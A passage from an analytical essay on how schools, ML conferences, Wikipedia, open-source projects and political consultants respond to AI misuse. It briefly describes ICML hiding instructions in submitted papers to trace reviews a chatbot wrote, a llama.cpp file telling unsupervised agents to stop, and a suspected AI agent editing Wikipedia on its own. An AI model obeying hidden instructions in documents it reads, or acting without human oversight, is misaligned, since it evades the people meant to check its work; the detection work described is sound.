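| Allow AI, believing the harm is 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0 − 2 = −2 |

Anna and Ben are parents who are each deciding whether to let their child use AI. Whatever Ben does, Anna scores higher by allowing it, both before and after she reads about the risks. The same is true for Ben, so both allow it, and each scores −1 before the warning or −2 after it, although both would have scored 0 if they had both refused. The warning doubles their loss, which makes a ban more attractive to them, but it doesn't change what either will do alone. After the warning, allowing AI beats refusing by 1 point if Ben refuses and by 3 if he allows it, so Anna would pay more for a subscription when his child has one. These three effects are the main results of the parents'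 experiment.

Suppose a school surveys its parents and announces that most of them wish nobody used AI. The announcement doesn't change the numbers in the table, so Anna is still better off allowing AI even after she learns that Ben dislikes it as much as she does. It might have freed parents to act on their shared dislike of AI if they had been hiding it for fear of seeming old-fashioned.

A sufficiently alarming warning would change Anna's choice. If she believed the harm was 6, she would refuse whatever Ben did. If she believed it was 4, she would copy him, refusing if he refused (0 against −1) and allowing AI if he allowed it (−4 against −5). Some parents may be like this, since most parents in the 200-parent experiment said they would not let their child use AI if the child's peers didn't. Hearing that few teenagers used AI would help these parents refuse, but it would be untrue, since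 about 93 per cent of parents in the two main experiments said their own teenager had some experience of it.

Not everyone faces this dilemma. More than half of the parents who had read only about AI's benefits did not want a world without student AI use. A parent who thinks AI is good for her child does not object to other parents allowing it.

College students describe similar pressure. In the national sample of the Dartmouth survey, 39 per cent felt they had to use AI because their peers did, and 70 per cent said AI had made take-home work unfair. At Dartmouth itself, 40 per cent of current students felt that pressure, compared with 14 per cent of incoming students. Students may pick up the pressure on campus, but the difference could also reflect the greater demands of college work.

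Dartmouth recommends publishing students' self-reported AI use, arguing that they overestimate how much their peers use it. This might reassure some honest students that more of their peers are honest than they thought. But similar campaigns about student drinking have had little effect on average, and a student who suspects her classmates of lying to the researchers has no reason to believe the figures. Even if she believes them, she would still gain by copying when the lecturer marks students against one another.

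### Taking the temptation out of the exam

Universities have responded by changing how they assess students, which changes everyone's options at once. Princeton, where Prentice and Miller studied students' mistaken beliefs about drinking, had relied since 1893 on an honor code under which students took exams unsupervised and promised to report anyone they saw cheating. On 11 May 2026 the faculty voted almost unanimously to supervise all in-class exams (Bonette, 2026, *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams*).

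Princeton's honor code had relied on students to report cheating in unsupervised exams. In a 2025 survey by the student newspaper, however, 44.6 per cent of seniors said they had known of violations and chosen not to report them, according to WHYY's *Princeton ends century-old tradition of unsupervised exams amid AI concerns*. AACRAO, an American association of university registrars and admissions officers, reports that students themselves had pressed for supervision. They found cheating increasingly hard to spot, and feared that classmates would tease or ostracise them for reporting it, or publish their personal details online.

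Supervisors at Princeton note what they see without interrupting the exam, report it to the Honor Committee and testify if necessary. In the terms of the volunteer's dilemma, the university has appointed a volunteer who doesn't live alongside the accused. Stanford also used to expect students to report one another. In April 2026 its Faculty Senate voted unanimously to permit supervision of in-person assessments, after a trial that began in 2024 (Stanford University, 2026).

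There is little evidence about the effects of supervising exams. The Daily Princetonian's *AI-related Honor Code cases climb in latest five-year report* (2026) appeared in September, as supervisors returned to Princeton's exam rooms. The rise in cases came before that change, so it can't show whether supervision works. Future case numbers will also be hard to interpret, since supervisors could both deter cheating and catch more of it.

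Roberto Serrano, who teaches advanced mathematical economics at Brown University, allowed a take-home midterm for the first time after a fatal shooting in a Brown classroom in December 2025. According to Svrluga (2026), in *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating*, the average mark was 96, up from between the 60s and the 80s in the past, and nearly half the class got a perfect score. When Serrano and his assistants gave the exam to ChatGPT, it solved one problem in an oddly roundabout way that many students had also used.

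Serrano then held the final exam in person. The Next Web's *‘We cannot choose to become idiots’* reports that 18 students dropped the course and nine more skipped the exam. Of those 27 students, 22 had scored 100 on the midterm. Those who sat the final averaged 48. Serrano estimates that at least 50 students cheated on the midterm.

Some of the drop probably has other causes, because a final exam covers more material and may be harder. The average of 48 is also well below the averages in earlier years, which suggests that the exam was harder or the class had learned less. But neither explanation accounts for the suspiciously similar solutions or the perfect scorers who left. The case shows how much a take-home mark can overstate what students know, but not how much supervision reduces cheating across a university, since students may cheat more on the work they still do at home.

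In 2022, nearly all the assessment in Imas's course at Chicago was take-home, including short research proposals, policy papers and a midterm. He has since dropped the proposals and policy papers, and now uses in-class midterms to check that students know the basic models. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that schools could combine restrictions with AI tools that guide students through a problem instead of solving it. In the field experiment they described to parents, students who practised with such a tutor did better while they had it and suffered little or no harm afterwards.

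Chirikov warns that supervised exams test a narrow range of skills, and that universities also teach students to spend weeks writing, coding and struggling with a problem. He doubts that detection software can protect this kind of work, because other software rewrites AI text to look human, and he thinks a blanket ban would fail. Middlebury students' stated intentions are a little more encouraging about bans. In a class with no restrictions, 52.5 per cent said they would be likely to use AI, compared with 13.3 per cent in a class that banned it. However, the students were predicting their own behaviour, and they were answering researchers at their own college. Some students objected that a ban on AI in work done at home is unfair to those who obey it, because they lose out to classmates who use AI secretly.

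## AI-written peer reviews at machine learning conferences

Researchers face a similar temptation in peer review, when they judge one another's papers. In machine learning, they publish much of their best work at large annual conferences, including ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Typically, three or four volunteers from the field each read a submission, score it and write a review. Another volunteer, the area chair, weighs the reviews and recommends whether to accept the paper.

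Researchers review papers unpaid because they need others to review their own work. ICML requires authors to nominate one of themselves as a reviewer for each submission. The load has grown quickly. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, by Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), reports that submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) One reviewer surveyed for the paper compared the work to "an unpaid tax on doing research".

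Authors don't learn who reviewed their paper, and a review rarely shows how the reviewer wrote it. Even the area chairs at ICML 2026 did not know which rule on AI applied to each paper, according to *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, one chair's blog post. A reviewer who has a chatbot write the review therefore risks little criticism and saves time whatever other reviewers do. A careless review harms the paper's authors, and most reviewers are authors too, so the situation resembles the collective-action problem that students face with their essays.

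### Measuring a whole conference

Liang and colleagues (2024) made the first large estimate of AI use in peer reviews in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*. They estimated that AI could have substantially modified, beyond correcting spelling and grammar, between 6.5 and 16.9 per cent of the review text at four AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024. They found no such change in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals.

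Their method estimates AI's share of a large body of text without deciding who wrote any one review. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, who also used it, explain that it treats the text as a mixture of human and AI writing and finds the proportions that best fit the words in it. Suppose that "meticulous" appears in 1 per cent of the sentences people wrote before ChatGPT and in 11 per cent of the sentences a chatbot writes when asked for a review. If it now appears in 2 per cent of sentences, AI's share is about:

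(2 − 1)/(11 − 1) = 10 per cent

The real calculation uses many words at once. It can't identify which reviewers used AI, because many people write "meticulous" without it. It would also overestimate AI use if reviewers had started using words common in chatbot output in their own writing.

Later measurements classified individual reviews. Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University suspected that AI had written some of the reviews he received for a paper submitted to ICLR 2026 and asked for help on social media, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Pangram, which sells AI-text detection, then scanned every review at the conference. It classed 21 per cent (15,899) as entirely AI-written and found some AI involvement in more than half.

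Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) warn in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* that the 21 per cent may be too high. They collected 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier, used AI models to polish them or to write new reviews of the same papers, and ran five detectors on the results. Pangram's detector identified 98.3 per cent of the fully AI-written reviews and labelled none of the unedited human reviews as AI-written. But it also labelled 3.1 per cent of the AI-polished human reviews as AI-written.

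That kind of polishing can't explain much of the 21 per cent. Even if AI had polished all the other reviews at ICLR, the true share of fully AI-written reviews would be about 19 per cent. Reviewers who listed their own criticisms and had a chatbot write them up are a greater source of uncertainty, because a detector may class their reviews as AI-written even though a person made the judgements.

### What reviewers find acceptable

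*Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports a November 2025 survey in which the conference's organisers questioned people who had reviewed for the previous conference. About 40 per cent of respondents strongly preferred to review under a ban on AI, and about 30 per cent strongly preferred a rule that let reviewers give the paper to a chatbot. As authors, about half would have required a ban for their own papers. Only 74 of the 500 people contacted responded, and those with strong views were probably the most likely to do so. When authors made the actual choice, they required a ban for 29 per cent of papers.

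Kim and colleagues surveyed 1,486 reviewers and chairs in July 2026, after the conference had made its decisions. They asked which uses of AI would be acceptable if everyone followed the rules. At least 93 per cent of each group, including the reviewers who had not used AI, accepted AI for at least one activity. Support was highest for editing a reviewer's own text, understanding the paper and checking related research. It was much lower for drafting the review or judging the paper's strengths, weaknesses and originality.

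Many researchers also accept AI reviews that are openly labelled. In the ICML survey, 54 per cent supported some kind of trial of them alongside human reviews, and 30 per cent opposed it. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial at AAAI, another AI conference, where each of the 22,977 papers under full review received one labelled AI review. Participants surveyed in the trial preferred the AI reviews to human ones for technical accuracy and research suggestions.

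Nobody seems to have measured what reviewers think their colleagues do or approve of. Kim and colleagues asked whether respondents had seen or heard of particular cases of inappropriate use, but not how common they thought AI use was. Without such data, we can't tell whether reviewers misjudge one another as the Princeton students did. One hint comes from *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026*, a blog post by a reviewer who won one of the conference's top awards. Most peers the reviewer talked to about the subject said that AI-assisted reviewing was bad and that conferences shouldn't allow it. The anonymous answers were far more tolerant, perhaps because people condemn AI more readily in conversation, or because the peers were thinking of chatbots that write the whole review.

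### From disapproval to written rules

Authors who complained about a suspicious review didn't know the reviewer's name, so public criticism fell mainly on the conferences. In November 2025, after several days of complaints, ICLR responded with a plan to find and punish careless reviewers. It said that publishing its reviews had let researchers see problems that are visible only at scale.

The conferences' rules differ and have changed every year. The table draws on the published policies of ICLR, NeurIPS (2026) and ICML, and on Kim and colleagues' comparison of them.

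| Conference | Reviewers' use of AI |
|---|---|
| ICML 2025 | Banned |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Allowed for understanding concepts |
| ICLR 2026 | Allowed if disclosed and if the paper stays confidential |
| ICML 2026 | Banned for some reviewers; others could use it to understand papers and polish reviews |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Banned, except for the conference's own tool on designated papers |

ICML used two policies because any single rule would have alienated a large part of the community. Authors could insist on the stricter policy, which banned AI, for their papers, but then any of them who reviewed had to be willing to follow the ban too. Reviewers could choose either policy or say that either was fine, and the organisers did not impose the ban on anyone who had asked for the looser policy.

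ICLR did not penalise reviewers for using AI if their judgements were reasonable. It ran two AI detectors on all its reviews, 76,139 by its final count, and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-written (ICLR, 2026). The chairs took this into account when judging a review's quality. Reviewers whom chairs repeatedly flagged for poor work lose their place in the reviewing pool. ICLR had also threatened to reject the papers of careless reviewers, but its retrospective does not include the number of reviewers punished.

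ICML imposed the largest known penalties. It hid instructions in the papers it sent out, so that a review could carry a recognisable trace if the reviewer had given the file to a chatbot. A person checked every flagged case. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this detected AI use in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use it. The organisers deleted those reviews and removed from the pool 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews.

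Of the 506, 398 were the nominated reviewers for papers they had submitted, so the penalty extended to their own work. ICML rejected 497 of these papers, about 2 per cent of all submissions, without considering their merits. This was harsh on co-authors who had done nothing wrong, but it gives co-authors, who know the reviewer and may see how he or she works, a strong reason to insist that the reviewer follow the rules.

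NeurIPS has a similar penalty for gross negligence in reviewing, whether or not the reviewer used AI. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports that the conference overturned the decisions on 11 of 21,575 submissions because of a co-author's negligence.

### Whether the ban worked

Estimates of how many reviewers broke ICML's ban range widely.

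| Method | Result among reviewers working under the ban |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | About 1.5% of reviews carried the trace |
| Anonymous survey | 22.5% of reviewers admitted using AI |
| Pangram's detector | About 48% of sampled reviews contained AI-written text |

The 1.5 per cent figure is certainly too low, because the hidden instructions mainly caught people who copied a chatbot's answer straight into the form. The 48 per cent figure may overstate rule-breaking, because it includes reviews with only some AI text, and the ban exempted inadvertent use of AI through a grammar checker or web search. The survey is probably the best guide, although it relied on volunteers and left out people ICML had already caught.

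About 63 per cent of ICML's reviewers, or roughly 11,000 people, worked under the ban on using AI. If 22.5 per cent of those it did not catch used AI, then about 2,400 people broke the rule undetected, and ICML caught about one rule-breaker in six.

The ban still changed what reviewers did. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers who were happy with either policy, and whose assigned papers all allowed AI, to the ban (1,008 reviewers) or the looser rule (912). Pangram's detector classed 48 per cent of sampled reviews from the ban group as human-written, compared with 35 per cent from the other group. Among reviewers who didn't use AI and explained why, 62 per cent mentioned complying with the policy.

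Reviewers who had asked for the ban didn't reliably follow it either. The detector classified only 59 per cent of their reviews as human-written. They resemble the parents who wished no student could use AI but would still pay for their own child to have it.

It is unknown whether the penalties themselves deterred anyone, because ICML announced them in March 2026, after reviewers had submitted their work. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warns that reviewers who break the AI policy could lose all their submissions, so fear of punishment may account for some of the difference between the two groups. But the experiment compared the two rules, so it can't separate the effect of the threat from the effect of the request. If ICML catches fewer people next year, the reason could be that fewer use AI or that more of them know how to avoid detection.

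The experiment also gives reason to doubt that limited AI assistance does much harm. Among papers whose authors allowed the looser policy, ICML accepted 26.5 per cent of those it kept under that policy and 27.0 per cent of those it randomly moved to the ban. Reviews under the looser policy were about 7 per cent longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly higher, perhaps partly because of their length. These results can't show what happens when a chatbot does the judging, because the looser policy forbade that and many reviewers in both groups ignored their rules.

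### False accusations and objections

According to Kim and colleagues, ICML's organisers estimated a roughly 1 in 10,000 chance that their method would wrongly flag even one of the about 53,000 reviews under the ban.

Ordinary text detectors are much riskier where the rules allow polishing. Saha and colleagues point out that NeurIPS 2025 had more than 75,000 reviews, so a detector that wrongly flagged 3 per cent of them would produce 2,250 false accusations. Errors were also common when AI had translated a review, which would hurt people who draft in another language. They conclude that conferences can't currently enforce a rule that allows polishing but forbids all other uses of AI. ICML's organisers had anticipated part of this problem, acknowledging that allowing polishing would stop them from using certain detection tools.

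Many reviewers think AI assistance is legitimate. Of those who used AI at ICML 2026, about three quarters said it saved them time, and about as many said it improved their reviews. These are self-reports, and people often overestimate how much AI helps them. In the 2025 surveys, about 40 per cent of respondents said a ban on AI for writing would hamper them and might lead them to stop reviewing.

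Critics of the bans also argue that unenforceable rules "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors", as one survey respondent put it. They would hold reviewers responsible for the quality of their reviews, however they write them. Supporters of a ban also recognize that enforcement is difficult, but they expect any permitted use to expand until chatbots write whole reviews, so they consider a complete ban the only rule worth defending.

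Confusion about the rules also contributes to misuse. Under ICML's looser policy, 36.5 per cent of reviewers admitted to at least one forbidden use, such as asking AI to suggest criticisms. Another 41 per cent had used it to check a paper's technical correctness, which the policy didn't mention. Reviewers who thought some of their AI use might have been inappropriate often blamed their workload or said they hadn't known what was allowed. Conferences could address both problems without harsher penalties, by assigning fewer papers to each reviewer and publishing worked examples of what they allow.

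NeurIPS is instead trying to make AI use visible. It recruited volunteers for an experiment in which reviewers use a chatbot built into the reviewing site for some papers, and the conference records every exchange. For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who write or edit a review with AI to also submit their original assessment and their exchanges with the AI. It suggests that they consider skipping the AI and sending the original. Only reviewers who admit to using AI have to do this extra work, which gives reviewers another reason to hide their AI use.

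## AI-generated contributions to Wikipedia and open-source software

Conference reviewers who break a rule on AI usually stay anonymous to the authors they harm, but volunteers who write Wikipedia or open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read, reuse and propose changes to) do most of their work in public. A permanent record shows which account made each change, regular contributors get to know one another's work, and anyone may object to a change. If informal sanctions can limit the misuse of AI anywhere, they should be able to here.

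### Quick to write, slow to check

Adding an article to Wikipedia used to require finding and reading sources. A chatbot can now write a fluent article with references in under a minute, but some of those references may not exist, and other volunteers find that out only by looking them up. Wikipedia's page on large language models describes an "informal social contract" under which editors put effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. Pasting in a chatbot's answer breaks that contract, even if the person means well.

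Open-source projects have the same problem with bug reports and pull requests (proposed changes to the code). A *maintainer*, often an unpaid volunteer, has to read each one and decide what to do with it.

In the earlier essay example, all the students lose if they all use a chatbot. A stranger who sends a worthless bug report loses nothing, because all the harm falls on the maintainers, so strangers have no shared interest in restraint.

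### How Wikipedia arrived at a ban

Editors of the English Wikipedia began discussing chatbot text in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, according to Wikipedia's page on artificial intelligence. They settle such questions by discussing them openly and then judging whether they have reached consensus. In October 2023 they overwhelmingly rejected a draft policy on AI, and in January 2024 they failed to agree on any wording.

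A few editors who had noticed the same unnatural phrases in many Wikipedia articles formed a group to clean them up, WikiProject AI Cleanup, as 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* reported in 2024. Editors also compiled a public list, "Signs of AI writing", which includes promotional adjectives such as "breathtaking" and overuse of the word "moreover". In *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* (Roth, 2025), a product director at the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the site, compares the volunteers' response to an immune system.

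After failing to agree on a general rule, the community agreed on narrow ones. In a discussion that began in December 2024, editors agreed that administrators could discount or hide obvious chatbot comments in debates. During 2025 they decided against AI-generated pictures of living people, and then against most other AI-generated images.

In July 2025, Wikipedia editors overwhelmingly supported a faster way to delete articles that nobody had checked. Deletion normally requires a seven-day discussion, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. Under the new rule, an administrator can immediately delete an article that contains a chatbot's words to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", or plainly invented references. In August, editors declined to add emojis or Markdown (text formatting that chatbots often use) to the grounds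 for deletion. They rejected Markdown because it isn't a consistent sign of AI.

On 24 November 2025 the Wikipedia community adopted a guideline against using AI to write new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025), but it did not cover AI-written additions to existing articles. In early March 2026 a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited other pages (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed a stricter guideline, warned that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day".

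Editors accepted Lebleu's proposal on 20 March, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Adair reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and that support was overwhelming. The guideline prohibits using AI to generate or rewrite article text, with two exceptions. Editors may use it to suggest refinements to their own writing, as long as the AI adds no content of its own, and to translate articles from Wikipedias in other languages.

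Hannah Clover, a prominent editor, told Adair that AI text had been "really frowned upon for a while" and that she was glad to have an official rule. In Bicchieri's terms, many regular editors already had a normative expectation about AI text, and the vote put it in writing. The two earlier attempts probably failed because the tools were so new and a general policy had to cover so much. By 2026, editors had spent three years cleaning up AI text, and 404 Media reports that they were overwhelmed by complaints about it.

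Later that spring, Wikipedia went further with a guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, which lets volunteers undo a series of one person's edits without reviewing each one. The person must have a history of AI use and must also be blocked for it, be inactive or agree to the clean-up. Otherwise, other editors must first reach consensus on a noticeboard. The edits must also match the timing and pattern of others that are very likely AI-generated. If the person is the only significant author of an article, an administrator can delete it after five days. Anyone may restore the text, but whoever does so, rather than the volunteer who removed it, must first check all of it against its sources and take responsibility for it.

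### A few people do most of the policing

Wikipedia editors who suspect that AI wrote part of a page can add a warning banner to it. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, collected all 11,882 banners placed between October 2024 and September 2026. The banners came from 797 editors, three of whom placed about 70 per cent of those the researchers could trace to an editor. This fits the volunteer's dilemma experiments, in which large groups usually contained somebody willing to act. But the system could weaken quickly if those three editors lost interest.

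Editors placed 2,717 banners flagging suspected AI text in the first 14 months and 9,165 in the next ten, so the monthly average rose from about 190 to about 920. AI text may have become more common, or editors may have become quicker to flag it. Morgenstern and colleagues did not test whether the editors were right, so the cause of the rise can't be determined from the counts.

The study also shows a habit spreading among editors. Editors can give a reason for a banner, and early in 2026 most reasons described the text, such as its vocabulary or promotional tone. By late summer, many consisted only of a link, usually to the noticeboard where editors discuss suspected AI use. The three most active editors did this first, and the others followed about two months later. That looks like a small committed minority changing a convention, as in the naming experiment, although everyone may have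 adopted the same shortcut because the noticeboard's role was growing.

### curl and its security reports

In the case of curl, a free program for transferring data, most of the people who misuse AI are outsiders to the project. Its creator, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that up to 30 billion copies are in use, so the project treats reports of security flaws as urgent. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a talk by Stenberg on how AI had affected those reports. The project had long run a *bug bounty*, which paid between $500 and $10,000 for each genuine flaw.

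In May 2025 someone reported a flaw in the way curl handled HTTP/3, a protocol that web browsers use to load pages. The report included a demonstration and technical output that seemed to confirm the flaw. But the function named in the report did not exist in curl, and the output was fake. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on the report.

He estimates that one in six reports used to describe a real flaw, and that now only one in 20 or 30 does. Asking the reporters questions rarely helps, because many seem to paste the questions into a chatbot and reply with the apology it generates.

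Stenberg tried several ways to stop this. He made people declare on a form whether they had used AI, and they did so honestly for three or four reports. He banned offenders, but anyone could open a new account the next day. He also shamed them publicly. The project threatened to "ban you and ridicule you in public", according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, a post on software developer Michael Tsai's blog. Stenberg said shaming worked to some degree but didn't end the reports.

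In January 2026 the curl team received seven submissions within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*, and it ended its bounty at the end of that month. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed "too strong incentives" to make up problems. On 4 February Stenberg wrote that early data suggested ending the payments might not make much difference. A few days of data can't show much, but someone in his audience said that their project had never paid a bounty and had still seen a 600 per cent increase in such reports. Money probably explains only some of these reports, and Stenberg thinks many people sincerely believe a chatbot has found a flaw that they ought to report.

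Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, accepts the use of AI but expects people to check a tool's output before they send it to a volunteer. He has used AI tools to find more than 100 bugs that other methods had missed, and a ban on AI would have prevented those discoveries.

### What software projects require

Most projects that have written a policy take a similar view. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found AI policies in 245 of them. They added the policies of 36 other well-known projects and organisations, such as the Linux kernel, and classified all 281 policies by hand.

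| Rule | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permit or encourage AI in code | 83.3% | Scala compiler |
| Require close human involvement | 67.3% | Rust Analyzer: a person must understand the AI's work |
| Require disclosure | 48.8% | Deno: say so when proposing the change |
| Hold the contributor accountable | 43.4% | Mastodon |
| Forbid AI in communication | 27.8% | DuckDB: people must write the comments |
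| Forbid AI in code | 14.9% | Zig |

An earlier study, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora, 2026), found that 78 per cent of 118 policies allowed AI-assisted contributions. The difference between the two studies doesn't prove that projects are relaxing their rules, because the later one covered more projects and searched more kinds of file. Most popular projects had no AI policy that the researchers could find.

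Many maintainers accept AI-written code but expect contributors to write their own messages. Among policies that address communication, twice as many forbid AI as permit it. Bitcoin's maintainers, for example, expect people who report a problem to be able to describe it in their own words. Such a rule helps weed out people who don't understand what they are sending.

Hora and colleagues also counted 188 measures against low-quality AI contributions. Nearly half were threats to close pull requests with little or no review, and another fifth were threats to ban the sender. Other measures use a form of vouching, in which newcomers must win an insider's trust before they contribute. PocketBase, for example, temporarily let only existing collaborators propose changes, and Docusaurus requires the team's approval before anyone submits a significant change. Because the study counts written measures,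 it can't show how often projects carry out these threats or whether contributions improve.

### Regular members and strangers

Criticism works on people who care what a community thinks of them and expect to return to it. A Wikipedia editor with ten years of edits under one name could lose the trust of people she works with every week, whereas a stranger has no reputation there to lose.

Suppose somebody who knew nothing about security sent curl an AI-written report while the bounty was running. With even a one-in-100 chance of earning the smallest award of $500, the report would have been worth $5 on average for a few minutes' work. If banned, the sender would only have had to open another account. A regular contributor with the same odds would have risked losing years of goodwill for the same $5.

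A reader of Brockmeier's article proposed charging $10 for each report and paying $20 for each genuine flaw. Reporters would lose money on average unless at least half their reports were genuine. That would deter people who send whatever a chatbot writes, but it might also deter honest reporters. Before AI, one report in six was genuine, so reporters would have lost an average of $6.67 per report ($20 ÷ 6 − $10).

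Some strangers also respond to reproach with hostility. In *Can we ban AI for creating Wiki pages?*, a 2025 discussion among users of OpenWrt, software for internet routers, one contributor described undoing obviously AI-written edits to a page. The person who had made them responded with abuse and put the text back. The contributor eventually added a red warning to the page and wrote a separate page. The community then adopted a policy that requires human oversight and disclosure, and makes contributors responsible for what they post.

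AI agents that contribute on their own are even harder to embarrass. Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures, 26 of which exclude such agents. The maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running AI models, address agents in a file that coding tools are likely to read. They tell any agent working without human oversight to stop and to remove the project from its list of targets.

There is less evidence that reproach restrains regular members. Wikipedia's vote shows that a large majority of participating editors disapprove of AI-written articles, but not whether they avoid AI in private. At ICML, many reviewers who had asked to work under a ban on AI seem to have used it anyway. Wikipedia editors may be more consistent, since they choose their tasks and have no deadline, but nobody seems to have measured this.

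### Wrongful accusations and newcomers

Enforcement depends on recognising AI text, but Morgenstern and colleagues cite experiments in which untrained readers did little better than chance. They also compared the Wikipedia editors' reasons for calling a text AI-written with answers from 74 school and college students in Vermont. Many students took a neutral, unemotional tone as a sign of AI, while the editors often took enthusiasm as one. Morgenstern and colleagues conclude that people often call a text AI-written because it doesn't suit its setting.

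Detection software is less accurate on human writing that has been machine-translated. In one study, 14 detectors correctly identified human writing 96 per cent of the time on average, but only 76 per cent after a machine had translated it into English. This matters on Wikipedia because its guideline permits AI translation.

The guideline is meant to protect people who happen to write like a chatbot. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the guideline's warning that sanctions require more evidence than style alone, and its advice to check whether the text complies with Wikipedia's content policies. But a banner takes much less evidence than a sanction. About half of the banners in Morgenstern and colleagues' data included no reason, and a bare link to a noticeboard doesn't show the writer which sentences caused suspicion.

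In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor of 16 years' standing says that others wrongly accused them of adding AI text to an article they had mostly written themselves. Their complaints to Wikipedia's arbitration committee and the Wikimedia Foundation failed. The editor also describes a dispute in which a writer had to deny four times that they had used AI. The accuser hid text in the discussion to catch a chatbot drafting the replies, but didn't catch one. This is a one-sided account from somebody still in dispute and can't show how common such cases are, though it does show that long service doesn't always protect an editor from suspicion.

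Newcomers have more trouble following the rules even when they want to. The editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) relied on their knowledge of Wikipedia's policies to decide what to keep from a chatbot's answer, and newcomers don't have that knowledge yet. Wiki Education, a non-profit that teaches people to edit, found more and more text with signs of AI in its participants' work during 2025. Its report, *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, says this use of AI wasn't necessarily a problem.

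Open-source software projects have conflicting rules for disclosing AI use. Apache Kafka accepts a "Co-Authored-By" line, RustPython requires "Assisted-by" and forbids "Co-authored-by", and the maintainers of Requests want contributors to remove any line that credits AI as a co-author. The maintainers of mypy, a tool for checking Python code, close pull requests from new contributors if AI wrote most of the code with little human input. Hora and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how such measures affect legitimate contributors. Turning newcomers away may save maintainers time but leave fewer people to replace them later.

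### Rules that members write for themselves

Wikipedia and open-source projects have gone beyond criticizing misuse of generative AI and now enforce written rules, without waiting for legislation. The people who make these rules also check for violations and must follow the rules themselves. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources, considered this kind of participation important to lasting self-government. Any Wikipedia editor can join the debate over a guideline, while a software project's maintainers can usually set its policy alone.

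Members can also change their rules faster than most legislatures can amend a law. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 files that projects devote entirely to AI policy. Maintainers created 84 of them in 2026 and had already revised about half of the 92, often to tighten quality checks or clarify what contributors must disclose.

Volunteers can delete an article, close a pull request or block an account, but unlike a court, they can't fine anyone or find out who is behind a new account. Technical barriers can help with people who don't know the rules. Since September 2026, Wikipedia's editing software has warned people who paste in text with traces of chatbot output, before any volunteer has to read it.

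The maintainers of Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, add people who submit bad AI-generated work to a public "denouncement list" so that strangers have a reputation to lose. The list blocks people on it from contributing again, and other projects may consult it, so an offender could be unwelcome at projects they have never visited. An offender could still open a new account, and anyone listed by mistake would have to clear their name with every project that uses the list.

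## AI-generated political advertising

The political consultants who make American campaign advertisements adopted a rule against deepfakes before they had many to deal with, whereas Wikipedia's editors banned AI-written articles after three years of cleaning them up. In spring 2023 the board of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), made up of equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, voted unanimously to condemn "deep fake" content in campaigns. By late 2026, campaigns and their allies had spent well over $100 million on advertisements that used AI, and some of these seem to fit the association's definition of a deepfake.

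### A strict rule that binds few people

In its policy statement, the AAPC (2023) defined a deepfake as synthetic video, pictures or sound based on a real person, realistic enough to mislead voters about a candidate, party or issue, and intended to do so. It told its more than 1,600 members that such content already broke their code of ethics. Labelling an ad as fake would not excuse it, and no ad containing a deepfake could win one of the association's awards. The board made an exception for satire, as long as the audience was "in on the joke".

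Members sign the code every year, and the AAPC accepts complaints from outsiders, but the code applies only to active members. A consultant who never joined, or an advocacy group that makes its own videos, faces little risk of punishment under it.

Technology companies also set rules for the 2024 elections. According to PolitiFact, Meta made advertisers disclose AI in political ads, TikTok labelled some AI content automatically, and OpenAI banned campaigns from using its services. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called on both main parties and their presidential candidates to pledge not to deceive voters with AI.

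Campaigns did show restraint that year. An archive that New York University researchers built with the AAPC contained just 71 examples of AI political content, according to CSMaP's *When it Comes to Understanding AI’s Impact on Elections*. Jackson and Harper (2025) studied campaigns' early use of AI in *Promise and Peril*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American policy group. According to Tuquero's (2026) summary of the study in *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions*, campaigns were wary because they expected the press and the public to react badly. In Bicchieri's terms, a normative expectation was holding them back, and that kind of restraint lasts only as long as people expect consequences for breaking the rule.

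### From real words to invented ones

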